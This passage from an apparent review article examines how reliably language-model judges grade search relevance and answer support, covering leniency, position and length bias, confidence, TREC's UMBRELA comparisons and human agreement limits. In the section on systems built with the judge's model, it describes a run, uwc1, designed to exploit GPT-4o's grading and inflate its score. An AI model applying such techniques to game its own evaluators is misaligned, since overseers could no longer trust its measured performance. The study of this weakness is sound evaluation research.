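On the scale from 0 to 3, the four judges graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the annotators did and only 5% to 12% lower. Their grades were 0.46 to 0.90 too high on average. Most of these errors were moderate, with an irrelevant passage getting a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. When the judges had to answer yes or no, they were too generous on 19% to 45% of passages and too strict on 2% to 11%.

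Part of this imbalance comes from the passages. A judge can't underrate a passage with a grade of 0, and most passages have that grade. The published kappas imply that only about 15% of the 2020 passages were relevant on the yes-or-no scale. Dividing each kind of error by the number of passages on which it was possible gives a different picture:

| Judge, 2020 data | Irrelevant passages accepted | Relevant passages rejected |
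|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27% | 19% |

Only Gemma is clearly lenient by this measure, and Llama is, if anything, too strict. False acceptances still matter to developers because irrelevant passages are so common. About two thirds of the passages that Qwen accepted were irrelevant according to the annotators.

Newer models overrate passages less. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade most of the same passages. Its grades were too high by an average of 0.11 for 2019 and 0.19 for 2020. They had told the model how common each grade was and shown it a few graded examples, so its greater ability isn't the only possible reason for the improvement. The model also made serious errors in the other direction. It gave a grade of 0 to nearly a quarter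 (24%) of the passages in the 2019 data that annotators had graded 3.

### Confidence is little help

Yu and colleagues found that Gemma and Llama were, on average, about as confident in wrong verdicts as in right ones, so confidence would give a developer little help in choosing which verdicts to send to a person. They measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the label or choice it produced. On the 2019 passages, Gemma's average confidence was 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it did so wrongly. When Llama chose between two 2020 passages, its average was 0.982 for right choices and 0.981 for wrong ones.

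In about 75% of the ties, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders, even though it chose a different passage each time. Having a person review only the choices with confidence below 0.95 would therefore miss most of these contradictions.

Averages can hide useful differences near the top of the scale, such as between 0.99 and 0.9999. The paper doesn't test whether sorting the verdicts by confidence would help find more errors. Qwen's confidence differed somewhat on the 2019 pairs, at 0.974 for right choices and 0.946 for wrong ones.

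### Query words without an answer

A passage can repeat the words of a question without answering it. The library leaflet does this, and so does a chunk of an FAQ page that ends just before the answer.

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) found that models often accepted irrelevant passages that contained many of the query's words. They compared nine models' labels with those of TREC annotators on 4,222 passages from 2021 and 2022. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

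This difference could have other causes, so the researchers also added query words to text that was certainly irrelevant. They made each passage from 100 random words drawn from a collection of English texts and inserted the query at a random point. With a short prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top grade. Two longer prompts made this less common, and scattering the query's words through the text caused errors less often than inserting the query whole.

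Real but irrelevant passages misled the models more often than random words did, although GPT-4 mostly gave these passages a 1, which TREC still counts as not relevant. GPT-4o was misled least, especially by the random words. Higher agreement with annotators on ordinary passages only partly predicted smaller errors on the altered passages, with a correlation of −0.68 between kappa and error size across models and prompts.

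Yu and colleagues separated the words of a question from its meaning. They took passages that both the annotators and the judge had called irrelevant and put one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

- **An answer without the query's words:** a sentence stating that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger throughout their lives
- **The query's words without an answer:** a sentence presenting "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping
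- **The query itself**

When a passage gave the answer in other words, most models graded it 1 or 2 and rarely 3. When it had the words alone, Gemma graded it about as high as the real answer, while Qwen mostly gave it a 0. Inserting the query itself had the strongest effect, and Gemma gave most of these passages a 3. Mistral and Qwen were relatively resistant.

Yu and colleagues attribute the scarcity of 3s in the first case to a failure to recognise meaning when the words don't match. But a 2 is arguably correct for one good sentence in an otherwise irrelevant passage, since the scale reserves 3 for passages dedicated to the query. The reader also has to know that a goldfish is a cyprinid. The second and third cases are better evidence, because neither sentence justifies raising the grade to 2 or 3.

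Shared words explained little of Llama's leniency in the INEX study. The irrelevant articles there had all ranked highly in searches, so they probably varied less in how many query words they contained. Stronger models can still wrongly accept irrelevant passages. One example from Agichtein and colleagues pairs a query for the name of a baby nurse with a passage stating that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse". Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the passage a 2, and the annotators gave it a 0.

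### Shorter and longer versions

Yu and colleagues also tested whether passage length affects the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote passages to be shorter or longer, then checked that the meaning had not changed. For comparison, it also rewrote them in the active or passive voice.

Shortening a passage lowered its grades from all four judges. Lengthening a passage raised low initial grades but sometimes lowered high ones. The active and passive versions had nearly the same effect.

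The result for longer passages is weak evidence. The researchers chose the passages by the judge's original grade, and a 0 can only go up and a 3 can only go down, so any rewriting that made the judge's grades less stable would produce much the same pattern. That doesn't explain why shortening consistently lowered grades, although some summaries may have lost a detail that Gemini missed when checking its own work.

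If judges mark down short passages, a judge that grades each context separately may score the longer of two contexts higher even when both contain the same answer, contrary to the strict Ragas definition.

### Stronger judges and order

GPT-4o does much better than the small models at comparing passages. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, used similar pairs from TREC 2020 and 2021 and the same rule for ties. They tried 12 prompts written by language models and 12 written by people with research experience in information retrieval. These are the shares of pairs on which the judge chose the better passage in both orders:

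| Judge | Prompts written by models | Prompts written by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 33% |

With the model-written prompts, GPT-4o can have tied on at most 15% of the pairs. Results for the human prompts varied so much that a few prompts must have failed almost completely, while others did about as well as the model-written ones. Those few failures probably explain why the human prompts had a lower average.

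Leading models from 2026 are more stable still, at least when they compare answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often a judge's verdict changed when two answers swapped places. MT-Bench contains chatbot answers of varying quality, and JudgeBench contains harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct:

| Judge | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench |
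|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so the figures might be different with full reasoning.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal an order effect. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time when the order stayed the same. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges of edited images, qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the images, but only 10.5% when they repeated the identical request.

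Order matters more when the texts are similar in quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of the same news article that were about the same length. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed the judges' choice on 24% to 53% of the pairs. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article in the prompt. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, it chose the second summary in both orders for 26% of pairs and the first for 7%.

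The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons before the researchers made the summaries similar in length, and a slightly longer one still won 57% afterwards. Longer summaries may have won because they contained more information. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict in chatbot answers.

A judge's order bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second summary in 794 pairs and the first in only one. Yet in Norman and colleagues' study of chatbot answers, swapping the order changed its verdict only 12% of the time. GPT-5.4 had a clearer position bias than most judges in that study, but in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertising, it was the only one of eight judges with no clear position bias.

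### What swapping the order achieves

Asking in both orders cancels a steady preference for one position, but it doesn't reveal which text is better when the two choices conflict. Suppose a judge favours passage A over passage B by an amount d and gives a bonus b to whichever comes first. It chooses A when

d + b > 0 if A comes first

d − b > 0 if B comes first

Suppose a judge prefers one passage to another by d, but adds a bonus b to whichever passage is in a favored position. Its preference for that passage is d + b in one order and d − b in the other, so it picks a different winner in each order when d is smaller than b. Averaging the two values gives d, the judge's real preference. But this requires a judge that reports how strongly it prefers a passage. If it only names a winner, conflicting choices average to a tie.

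Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders can sometimes break the tie. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.97 when A comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, the average is 0.585 and A wins. This helps little with the small models, because in three quarters of the ties that Yu and colleagues found, both confidences were above 0.95, so the average must lie between 0.475 and 0.525.

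Swapping the order of the passages makes an average over many pairs more precise. Suppose Gemma compares passages from two search programs, the first program's passage is always better, and Gemma makes errors at the rates from 2019. Judging each pair in both orders would then estimate the first program's lead as precisely as judging roughly 2.2 times as many pairs once each, in random order. But it takes twice as many calls per pair, so a developer with plenty of questions would do almost as well by using the extra calls on new pairs. For some tasks, the order hardly affects the total. In *Joint Consistency* (2026), which combines a judge's comparisons of solutions to maths problems, using one order instead of both changed the final accuracy by only 0.22 percentage points on average.

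Another remedy is to let the judge call two texts equal. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, this option alone made the verdicts less consistent in six of eight set-ups. It worked better when the judge also assessed the summaries on four separate criteria and wrote down its analysis before choosing. This cut inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65% compared with the four-criteria method without the written analysis or the "equal" option. But the judge then consistently named a winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Without human labels, there is no way to tell whether the many pairs it called equal really were.

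How much these ties matter depends on what the developer wants to know. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that a judge that changes its choice when two nearly equal texts are swapped does little harm to a ranking, because ranking either text first is almost right. They had judges compare school texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty. Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders for only 22% of the pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, but their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on pairs that people had placed far apart predicted ranking quality well, while consistency on close pairs did not.

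This is a reasonable defence of a judge that can't separate two good passages. It doesn't excuse the small models' ties between the best passages and the unacceptable ones, a kind of pair where Brocai and Becker consider a reversal a real error. A tie also doesn't help a developer who needs to choose between two contexts for a single question.

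## Judging relevance at TREC: trained annotators against a model

Yu and colleagues tested small models against grades from TREC's trained annotators. In 2024, TREC compared its annotators with a much stronger model, GPT-4o. The model's grades put 77 sets of search results in nearly the same order as the annotators' grades did, and the organisers concluded that a model could replace people when the aim is to rank search systems. Clarke and Dietz disagreed, partly because one of the 77 sets had been built to exploit the model judging it.

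### How TREC grades search results

For its 2024 RAG track, TREC gave research teams 301 questions, which it calls topics, and a collection of 113.5 million passages, mostly 500 to 1,000 characters long. The topics came from recent Bing searches and kept their awkward wording, as in "how bad did the vietnam war devastate the economy in 1968". A team's search program returned a ranked list of passages for every topic, and TREC calls one program's lists a run. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs.

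Nobody can read 113.5 million passages, so NIST pools the first 20 passages from each run, and an annotator grades every passage in the pool. The 27 pools graded entirely by hand had 332 passages on average. The annotators used the 0 to 3 scale from TREC's earlier tests, except that a passage dedicated to the query could now get a 3 for a partial answer.

For the question about the library's Saturday hours, the leaflet should get a 1, the council notices a 2, and a passage only about the opening hours a 3. The difference between a 2 and a 3 is therefore similar to the difference between a padded and a focused context in the Ragas experiment.

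The main score for a run is nDCG@20. It adds up the grades of the first 20 passages, with less weight for those further down, and divides the total by the highest total possible for that topic.

### The UMBRELA judge

Microsoft has used language models alongside expert annotators to assess Bing's results since late 2022. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, reproduced its method as free software, with GPT-4o as the judge. The prompt defines the four grades, supplies a query and a passage, and asks the model to consider:

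1. what the searcher probably wants
2. how well the passage matches that
3. how trustworthy the passage is
4. how much weight each of these deserves in the final grade

The model must return only the grade, so it can't work through these steps in writing. Trustworthiness isn't part of TREC's scale, so a model that follows the prompt closely could mark down a passage that answers the question but looks unreliable.

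Upadhyay and colleagues tested the judge on five earlier years of TREC data. The second column of kappas treats grades 2 and 3 as relevant and the others as irrelevant:

| TREC data | κ, four grades | κ, relevant or not | τ for rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2020 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 2021 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 2022 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 2023 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

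The model's grade matched the annotators' for about 75% of the passages they had graded 0, but for only 30% of those they had graded 2. Other prompting methods haven't clearly done better. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of roughly 0.20 to 0.45 for its own method.

Some disagreements look like human errors. For a query about the daily life of Thai people, an annotator gave a 3 to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag, and GPT-4o gave it a 0. But the labels for the earlier years were public, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training, which would make its agreement look too high.

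Farzi and Dietz ran the same prompt on the 2023 data with Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's kappa for the four grades (0.23) was lower than GPT-4o's, but its tau (0.95) was higher.

### The 2024 comparison

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, used UMBRELA on all 301 topics of the RAG track. TREC had released these topics only weeks before the deadline, so GPT-4o can't have seen the human grades. NIST's annotators chose topics that interested them and worked in three ways:

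- **Fully manual:** they graded the whole pool without any help (27 topics).
- **Filtering:** UMBRELA first removed the passages it had graded 0, and people graded the rest without seeing its grades (29 topics).
- **Post-editing:** UMBRELA removed the same kind of passages, and people saw its grades for the rest and could change them (30 topics).

The model was more generous than the annotators. These are the average numbers of passages per topic for the 27 fully manual topics:

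| Grade | Annotators | UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 172 | 108 |
| 1 | 73 | 115 |
| 2 | 57 | 77 |
| 3 | 27 | 33 |

Even with the best possible overlap, these totals mean that people and the model gave different grades to about a fifth of the passages.

The annotators and the model both gave a 3 to 263 passages. The model gave a 3 to another 384 passages that annotators gave a 2. It therefore often rated a passage as dedicated to the query when the annotator thought the answer was unclear or surrounded by other text. The model may be lenient about superfluous text in particular, which a judge should penalise under the strict Ragas definition.

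Upadhyay and colleagues attribute part of UMBRELA's generosity to inferences that people find unwarranted. On a topic about what change Marius made in the Roman Empire, UMBRELA gave a 3 to a passage of clues that describes him accurately but never names him, while the annotator gave it a 0. The annotators could be generous too. For a query about cancer rates on the east coast, one gave a 3 to a passage about people of Eastern European descent. UMBRELA gave it a 0, and the researchers agree with the model.

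These disagreements had little effect on the ranking of the runs. Tau between the two rankings was 0.89 for nDCG@20, or about 160 reversed pairs out of 2,926, and 0.94 when the score covered the first 100 passages. On single topics, however, tau averaged only 0.55, so the two sets of grades ordered more than a fifth of the pairs differently. Averaging over topics removes much of this disagreement. Tau for the overall ranking averaged 0.77 with 9 randomly chosen topics and 0.81 with 18.

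A language model judge is therefore much more reliable for comparing search programs overall than for comparing them on a particular question.

### Does it help to have people correct the model?

Filtering and post-editing cut the number of passages people had to read by about 40%. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the rankings from each arrangement with those from the fully manual topics. They found that the rankings from corrected grades were no closer to the manual ones than UMBRELA's own, and concluded that the human work brought no obvious benefit.

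The experiment can't really establish this, because people worked on different topics in each arrangement. A system may do better on one set of topics than another, so the rankings would differ somewhat even with perfect grades. A proper test would need both manual and corrected grades for the same passages.

People who saw the model's grades agreed with it more. On single topics, tau between their ranking and UMBRELA's averaged 0.72, compared with 0.62 for filtering and 0.55 for manual grading. The model's grades may have helped them notice things, or they may have deferred to it. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier collection of Brazilian court decisions in which an expert reviewed a model's grades and agreed with all of them. The collection's creators warned that reviewers tend to accept a grade unless it is clearly wrong.

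Filtering has another drawback, which is that people never see the relevant passages that the model mistakenly removes.

### Disagreement among the best systems

In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, Clarke and Dietz argue that the model and people disagree about the best systems despite the tau of 0.89. Leaving out the 15 weakest of the 75 systems lowered tau only to 0.84 (0.85 in another passage). But among the 20 systems that people scored highest, tau was 0.51, which means the model ordered about a quarter of the pairs of those systems differently from people. Among the best 15, tau was 0.56. The system the model ranked first was fifth in the human ranking, and the one people ranked first was sixth in the model's.

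This is a serious problem for researchers who want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. But the model may not be the cause, because the best systems have similar scores and a different annotator would probably also have changed their order. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise, since people judged only 27 topics. Tau rose from 0.77 with 9 topics to 0.89 with 27, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement is random and would shrink further with more topics.

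A second set of human grades for the same 27 topics would show how much of the disagreement comes from the model. Upadhyay and colleagues didn't have the money or time to collect one.

### Systems built with the judge's model

More topics wouldn't help if the judge favours particular systems. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly classifies the library leaflet as answering the question about Saturday hours. A search program that uses GPT-4o to sort its results would put the leaflet first, and a GPT-4o judge would then give that program a higher score than it deserves, but wouldn't do the same for a program that makes different mistakes.

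Clarke and Dietz describe a run, uwc1, that a team designed to exploit this weakness. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked fifth when UMBRELA judged relevance and 28th when people did. It is probably also the system that Clarke and Dietz report as scoring 0.81 with the model and 0.63 with people. The ranks are better evidence than the scores, because a more generous judge may raise every system's score.

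Using a judge to sort results can also improve a search. The same team re-ranked the track's standard run by sorting its passages according to grades from a model. The run rose from 9th to 4th place when people judged it and from 7th to 3rd when UMBRELA did. A system's high score is therefore not necessarily false just because the system uses the judge's model.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did this. They re-ranked all the submitted runs with UMBRELA's grades, then scored the results once with those grades and once with the human ones. Nearly all the runs improved under the human grades. But tau between the two resulting rankings of systems fell to 0.63 among the top 60 and 0.44 among the top 20. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means UMBRELA put seven of the ten pairs in the opposite order from the human grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under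 UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human ones.

The inflated scores are convincing evidence of circularity, since the systems had in effect been given the answers. The fall in tau is harder to interpret because re-ranking every run in the same way makes the runs more alike, and human scores between 0.68 and 0.72 leave little difference to rank them by. Re-ranking with a different model would have shown how much of the fall came from this similarity alone. The experiment is also an extreme case, because real teams wouldn't have the judge's exact grades.

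Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested a more varied set of judges. They had eight re-ranking models each judge the search results of all eight. Every judge rated its own results highest, followed by those of models from the same family. A judge's preference for its own results is almost guaranteed, because a model that accepts every passage above a certain score and also sorts passages by that score will put all the passages it accepts first in its own list. The preference for related models is more worrying because it suggests that they share errors. A developer who uses one version of a model to search and another to judge could have the same problem.

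These re-ranking models agreed with TREC's annotators at least as well as UMBRELA in about 40% of the comparisons. This supports Clarke and Dietz's view that judging relevance and ranking search results are basically the same task. They predict that agreement between model and human rankings will decline as more search systems include a model judge.

### Are the rankings good enough?

Upadhyay and colleagues claim that UMBRELA can replace manual grading for comparing whole runs in evaluations like TREC. This is a narrower claim than saying that a model can judge any passage as well as a person. They also argue that UMBRELA is cheap enough to grade all 301 topics, whereas people graded only 27.

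*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which Clarke and Dietz co-wrote, had found a similar result with GPT-3.5. The model's kappa with TREC's annotators was only 0.26, but the top run stayed the same and tau was 0.86. The model's grades were also worse at separating systems. By one common score, they showed a significant difference between the two runs in 65% of pairs, compared with 72% for human grades.

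Clarke and Dietz also argue on principle that only people can decide what is useful, because search engines serve people. They hold this however well a model's rankings match those based on human judgments. One can accept this and still use a model for most comparisons, as long as people regularly check a sample. The uwc1 case suggests that these checks should include systems built with the same model as the judge, because errors about them may not show up in the average agreement.

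### The 2025 track

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues describe a harder task in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (March 2026). A program wrote the 105 topics, each a request of two or three sentences, from groups of related searches. In one, a person asks how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment and training have changed. Language models divided each request into simpler sub-questions, which people checked and edited.

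Grades depended on how many of these sub-questions a passage covered:

- 0: unrelated to the request
- 1: general information only
- 2: one sub-question
- 3: two or three sub-questions
- 4: four or more sub-questions

NIST's annotators graded passages for 22 topics. The organisers also collected grades from models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen3 model, and invited teams to submit their own grades.

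Agreement on single passages was low. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same grade as people 34% of the time (kappa 0.21), compared with 27% for the organisers' group of models (kappa 0.18) and 29% for GPT-5 (kappa 0.10). Exact agreement isn't very informative here, because one submission agreed with people on 32% of passages and had a kappa of zero, which means it did no better than chance. Only the best model's kappa suggests that its 34% was better than chance.

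The instructions may explain some of this. The models were instructed to lower the grade by one if a passage contained some irrelevant information and by two if it contained a lot. The published description of the human scale has no such deduction. If a passage answers one sub-question among irrelevant material, a person should give it a 2, but a model that follows its prompt should give it a 1 or a 0. TREC's passages are blocks of text cut from longer documents, so such passages must be common. As in several of the earlier experiments, the people and the judge used different definitions of relevance.

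The rankings still matched well. The published scores of the 46 search runs give a tau of about 0.92 for nDCG@30. Both rankings had the same ten runs in the top ten, with the first two in the same order. Among the 20 runs that people scored highest, tau was about 0.81, compared with 0.51 the year before. That comparison is too favourable, because 20 of 46 runs is a larger share than the previous year's 20 of 75. Among the best 12, which is about the same share as 20 of 75, tau was still about 0.67.

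These results weaken the objection that automatic rankings fail among the best systems, at least for a judge that combines several models, but they don't settle the question of circularity. The organisers' own run, re-ranked with a Qwen3 model, came seventh in both rankings even though the judges included a Qwen3 model. However, this is only one run, and no team is known to have tried to exploit the 2025 judge as uwc1 did.

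### How far people agree with each other

People often disagree about relevance, so a kappa of 0.42 to 0.50 isn't necessarily poor. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) is the classic study of this disagreement. For topics from TREC's fourth year, two more annotators judged documents that a first annotator had already labelled relevant or not. Voorhees measured overlap, the number of documents that both people called relevant divided by the number that at least one did. Overlap was between 0.42 and 0.49 for pairs of annotators and 0.30 for all three.

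Voorhees concluded that a search system can't realistically be expected to do better than 65% precision at 65% recall, because that is roughly how well one person's relevance judgments match another's. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports nearly the same figures for a later, smaller evaluation.

Her more influential finding was that these disagreements hardly changed the ranking of search systems. Tau between rankings based on different people's labels was around 0.9. This is the main reason TREC normally uses only one annotator per topic, and why a tau of 0.89 for a model seems good.

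Voorhees's topics came with detailed descriptions of what the searcher wanted, while newer ones are often just a few words. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues therefore repeated her study on the 2019 data, with eight retrieval researchers as the new annotators, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025). The new annotators' kappa with the original ones was 0.28 to 0.31 when judgments were simply relevant or not relevant, and 0.11 to 0.19 on the four-grade scale. Tau between the system rankings was still 0.88 to 0.90.

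UMBRELA had a kappa of 0.50 with the original annotators on the same collection, and a tau of 0.89. These figures don't show that GPT-4o judges relevance better than eight researchers, because Parry and colleagues included all the passages graded at least 1 but only some of the irrelevant ones, on which people agree more easily. UMBRELA graded all the irrelevant passages as well.

Parry and colleagues also asked the annotators to write down how they had understood each query. For a query about types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, in cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. Another imagined a medical reader who already knew the conditions and wanted only the connection between them, and this annotator rejected nearly every passage. Both readings are reasonable, and a judge that sees only the query has no way to tell which annotator it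 should agree with.

Some disagreements were about how much a passage has to explain by itself. In a few cases, a passage answered the query but referred to its subject only as "it" or "they", and the original annotator gave the passage a 0 while a new one gave it a 3. The library context in which the useful sentence begins with "It" could divide annotators in the same way.

New human labels also changed the rankings of systems based on large language models, or trained on their output, more than those of other systems, and often lowered them. Two groups of people can disagree about such systems, so disagreement between UMBRELA and TREC's annotators isn't always a sign of the model's bias.

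### Four auditors and three models

The NormasTCU collection allows a more direct comparison because several people and several models graded the same items. Fernandes and colleagues had four auditors at Brazil's federal court of accounts judge how well the court's regulations matched 46 search queries. Each auditor graded most of the 812 query-document pairs on a three-level scale (irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant). DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 then each graded all the pairs with two prompts.

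All the auditors agreed on 54% of the pairs. On 18%, at least one called the document relevant and another called it irrelevant. Ambiguous queries caused some of the disagreement. The query "rules of procedure", for instance, could refer to the court's rules or to those of its training institute, and amendments to either might count too.

Fernandes and colleagues used a version of kappa in which a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one:

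| Who is compared | Weighted κ |
|---|---|
| Two auditors | 0.55–0.73 |
| A model and an auditor | 0.32–0.53 |
| Two models, or one model with two prompts | 0.63–0.91 |

The auditors agreed with each other more than any model agreed with any of them. The models also agreed with each other more than with people, so they must share some errors. Adding more models to a group of judges won't remove these shared errors.

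The most useful evidence comes from the pairs on which all the auditors agreed, because differences of opinion can't excuse a model's mistakes there. The ranges cover the two prompts:

| Judge | Matched "irrelevant" (360 pairs) | Matched "relevant" (66 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76–77% | 71–82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51–53% | 85–86% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 48–62% | 85–86% |

GPT-5 mini found some relevance in nearly half of the documents that every auditor had rejected. The auditors had some advantages because they had helped to maintain the collection and saw a summary of each document that had one, while the models received only the full text. But the errors, like UMBRELA's, are mostly overestimates of relevance.

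Fernandes and colleagues also ranked 15 search systems with each set of grades and compared each ranking with one based on the auditors' average grades. For nDCG@10, tau was 0.81 to 0.92 for the models and 0.94, 0.92, 0.54 and 0.54 for the four auditors. They suggest that a model may be a reasonable choice when only one person is available. However, the two lowest-scoring auditors had left 99 and 87 pairs ungraded, which probably explains much of the difference. The other two graded almost everything, and their tau was at least as high as the best model's.

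Tau also depended on the choice of score. For recall@10, the share of all relevant documents that a system returns in its first ten results, the models' tau was only 0.77 to 0.85. Each query had only about six or seven relevant documents, so one wrong label could change a system's score considerably.

### How high can a judge's agreement go?

Because a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, the limit lies above the human figure. Suppose that half of a set of passages are relevant by a standard that the annotators share, and that each annotator independently departs from it on 14% of passages. Two annotators then agree with each other on

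0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76

of the passages, which gives a kappa of 0.52. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* cites the same kappa from an earlier comparison of two sets of human judgements. A judge that always applied the shared standard would agree with each annotator on 86% of the passages, for a kappa of 0.72.

More generally, if the annotators' errors are independent and everyone accepts about the same share of passages, the highest kappa a judge can expect with one annotator is the square root of the kappa between two annotators:

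κ(highest) ≈ √κ(two annotators)

UMBRELA's kappa of 0.42 to 0.50 is close to the human figure of 0.52 but well below the limit of 0.72. That limit varies with the passages and the annotators. It would fall to 0.56 if human agreement were 0.31, the highest kappa that Parry and colleagues found between new and original annotators. For NormasTCU, the same rule gives a limit of roughly 0.74 to 0.85, and the best model reached 0.53. The rule is only approximate there because NormasTCU uses a weighted kappa.

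The limit is lower when people want different things from the same query, because a judge can't match two incompatible readings. A clearer description of what the searcher needs could raise the limit. Comparing the judge with the majority of several annotators per passage could also raise it, since this removes some of their individual errors. If a judge scored well above the limit on an old, public collection, the labels were most likely in its training data.

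## Judging support at TREC: is faithfulness really easier?

TREC's 2024 RAG track also tested faithfulness, which TREC calls support, using the same judge model, GPT-4o. The model matched the annotators about equally well on support and relevance. If faithfulness were as easy to judge as the 0.95 on WikiEval suggests, GPT-4o should have matched them much more closely on support.

### One sentence and one passage

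Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with NIST's annotators on 45 submissions and 36 topics. Each system had to divide its answers into sentences and cite passages for them. The annotators and GPT-4o read a sentence with the passage it cited and chose one of three grades:

- **Full support:** the passage supports everything in the sentence.
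- **Partial support:** the passage supports some of the sentence but not all of it.
- **No support:** the passage supports none of it.

Suppose the council's system writes "The library closes at 1 p.m. on Saturdays and has free parking" and cites the passage with the opening hours. Ragas would split this sentence into two statements and check each. TREC grades the whole sentence, so the right grade is partial support, which counts as half a point.

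Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget only covered checking the first. This probably made partial support more common than it should have been. If a sentence takes a closing time from one passage and parking rules from another, and cites both, the first passage can support only half of it.

The annotators graded 6,742 sentences on 22 topics from scratch. For the 4,165 sentences on the other 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's grade and could change it.

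### Mostly a dispute about partial support

GPT-4o gave the same grade as the annotators for 56% of sentences when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its grade. The published totals and percentages give this breakdown for the from-scratch topics, in percent of all sentences:

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: none | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
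| Annotator: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Annotator: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

In five out of six disagreements, either the annotator or GPT-4o had chosen partial support. GPT-4o gave the higher grade in 70% of disagreements. Most often, it chose partial support where the annotator chose no support. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes gives this grade when the passage shares the sentence's theme but doesn't support any of it.

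These figures give a kappa of 0.33 for the three grades. With only two grades, full support or not, agreement is 74% and kappa is 0.47. GPT-4o's kappas for relevance on earlier TREC data were 0.31 to 0.37 with four grades and 0.42 to 0.50 with two. The comparison is rough because the mix of labels differs, but it gives no evidence that support was easier to judge.

The human and GPT-4o rankings didn't agree more closely for support than for relevance either. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the 45 submissions was above 0.79 for support, compared with 0.89 for relevance. Part of that difference may come from the smaller number of topics.

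### What happens when people see the model's grade

The rise from 56% to 72% doesn't mean that GPT-4o was more accurate on the second set of topics. Suppose an annotator working alone would reject 10 of a judge's 100 verdicts, but accepts 4 of them because they are already on the screen. The judge's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, even though its verdicts are the same.

If the two sets of topics were equally difficult, one can estimate how often people gave way. Let q be the share of would-be disagreements in which an annotator adopts GPT-4o's grade:

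0.56 + 0.44q = 0.72, so q ≈ 0.36

Almost all of the change was in disagreements involving partial support, which fell from 37% of sentences to 20%. Direct conflicts between full and no support stayed at 7% to 8%. One would expect this if people defer to the model when they are unsure and overrule it when they think it is plainly wrong.

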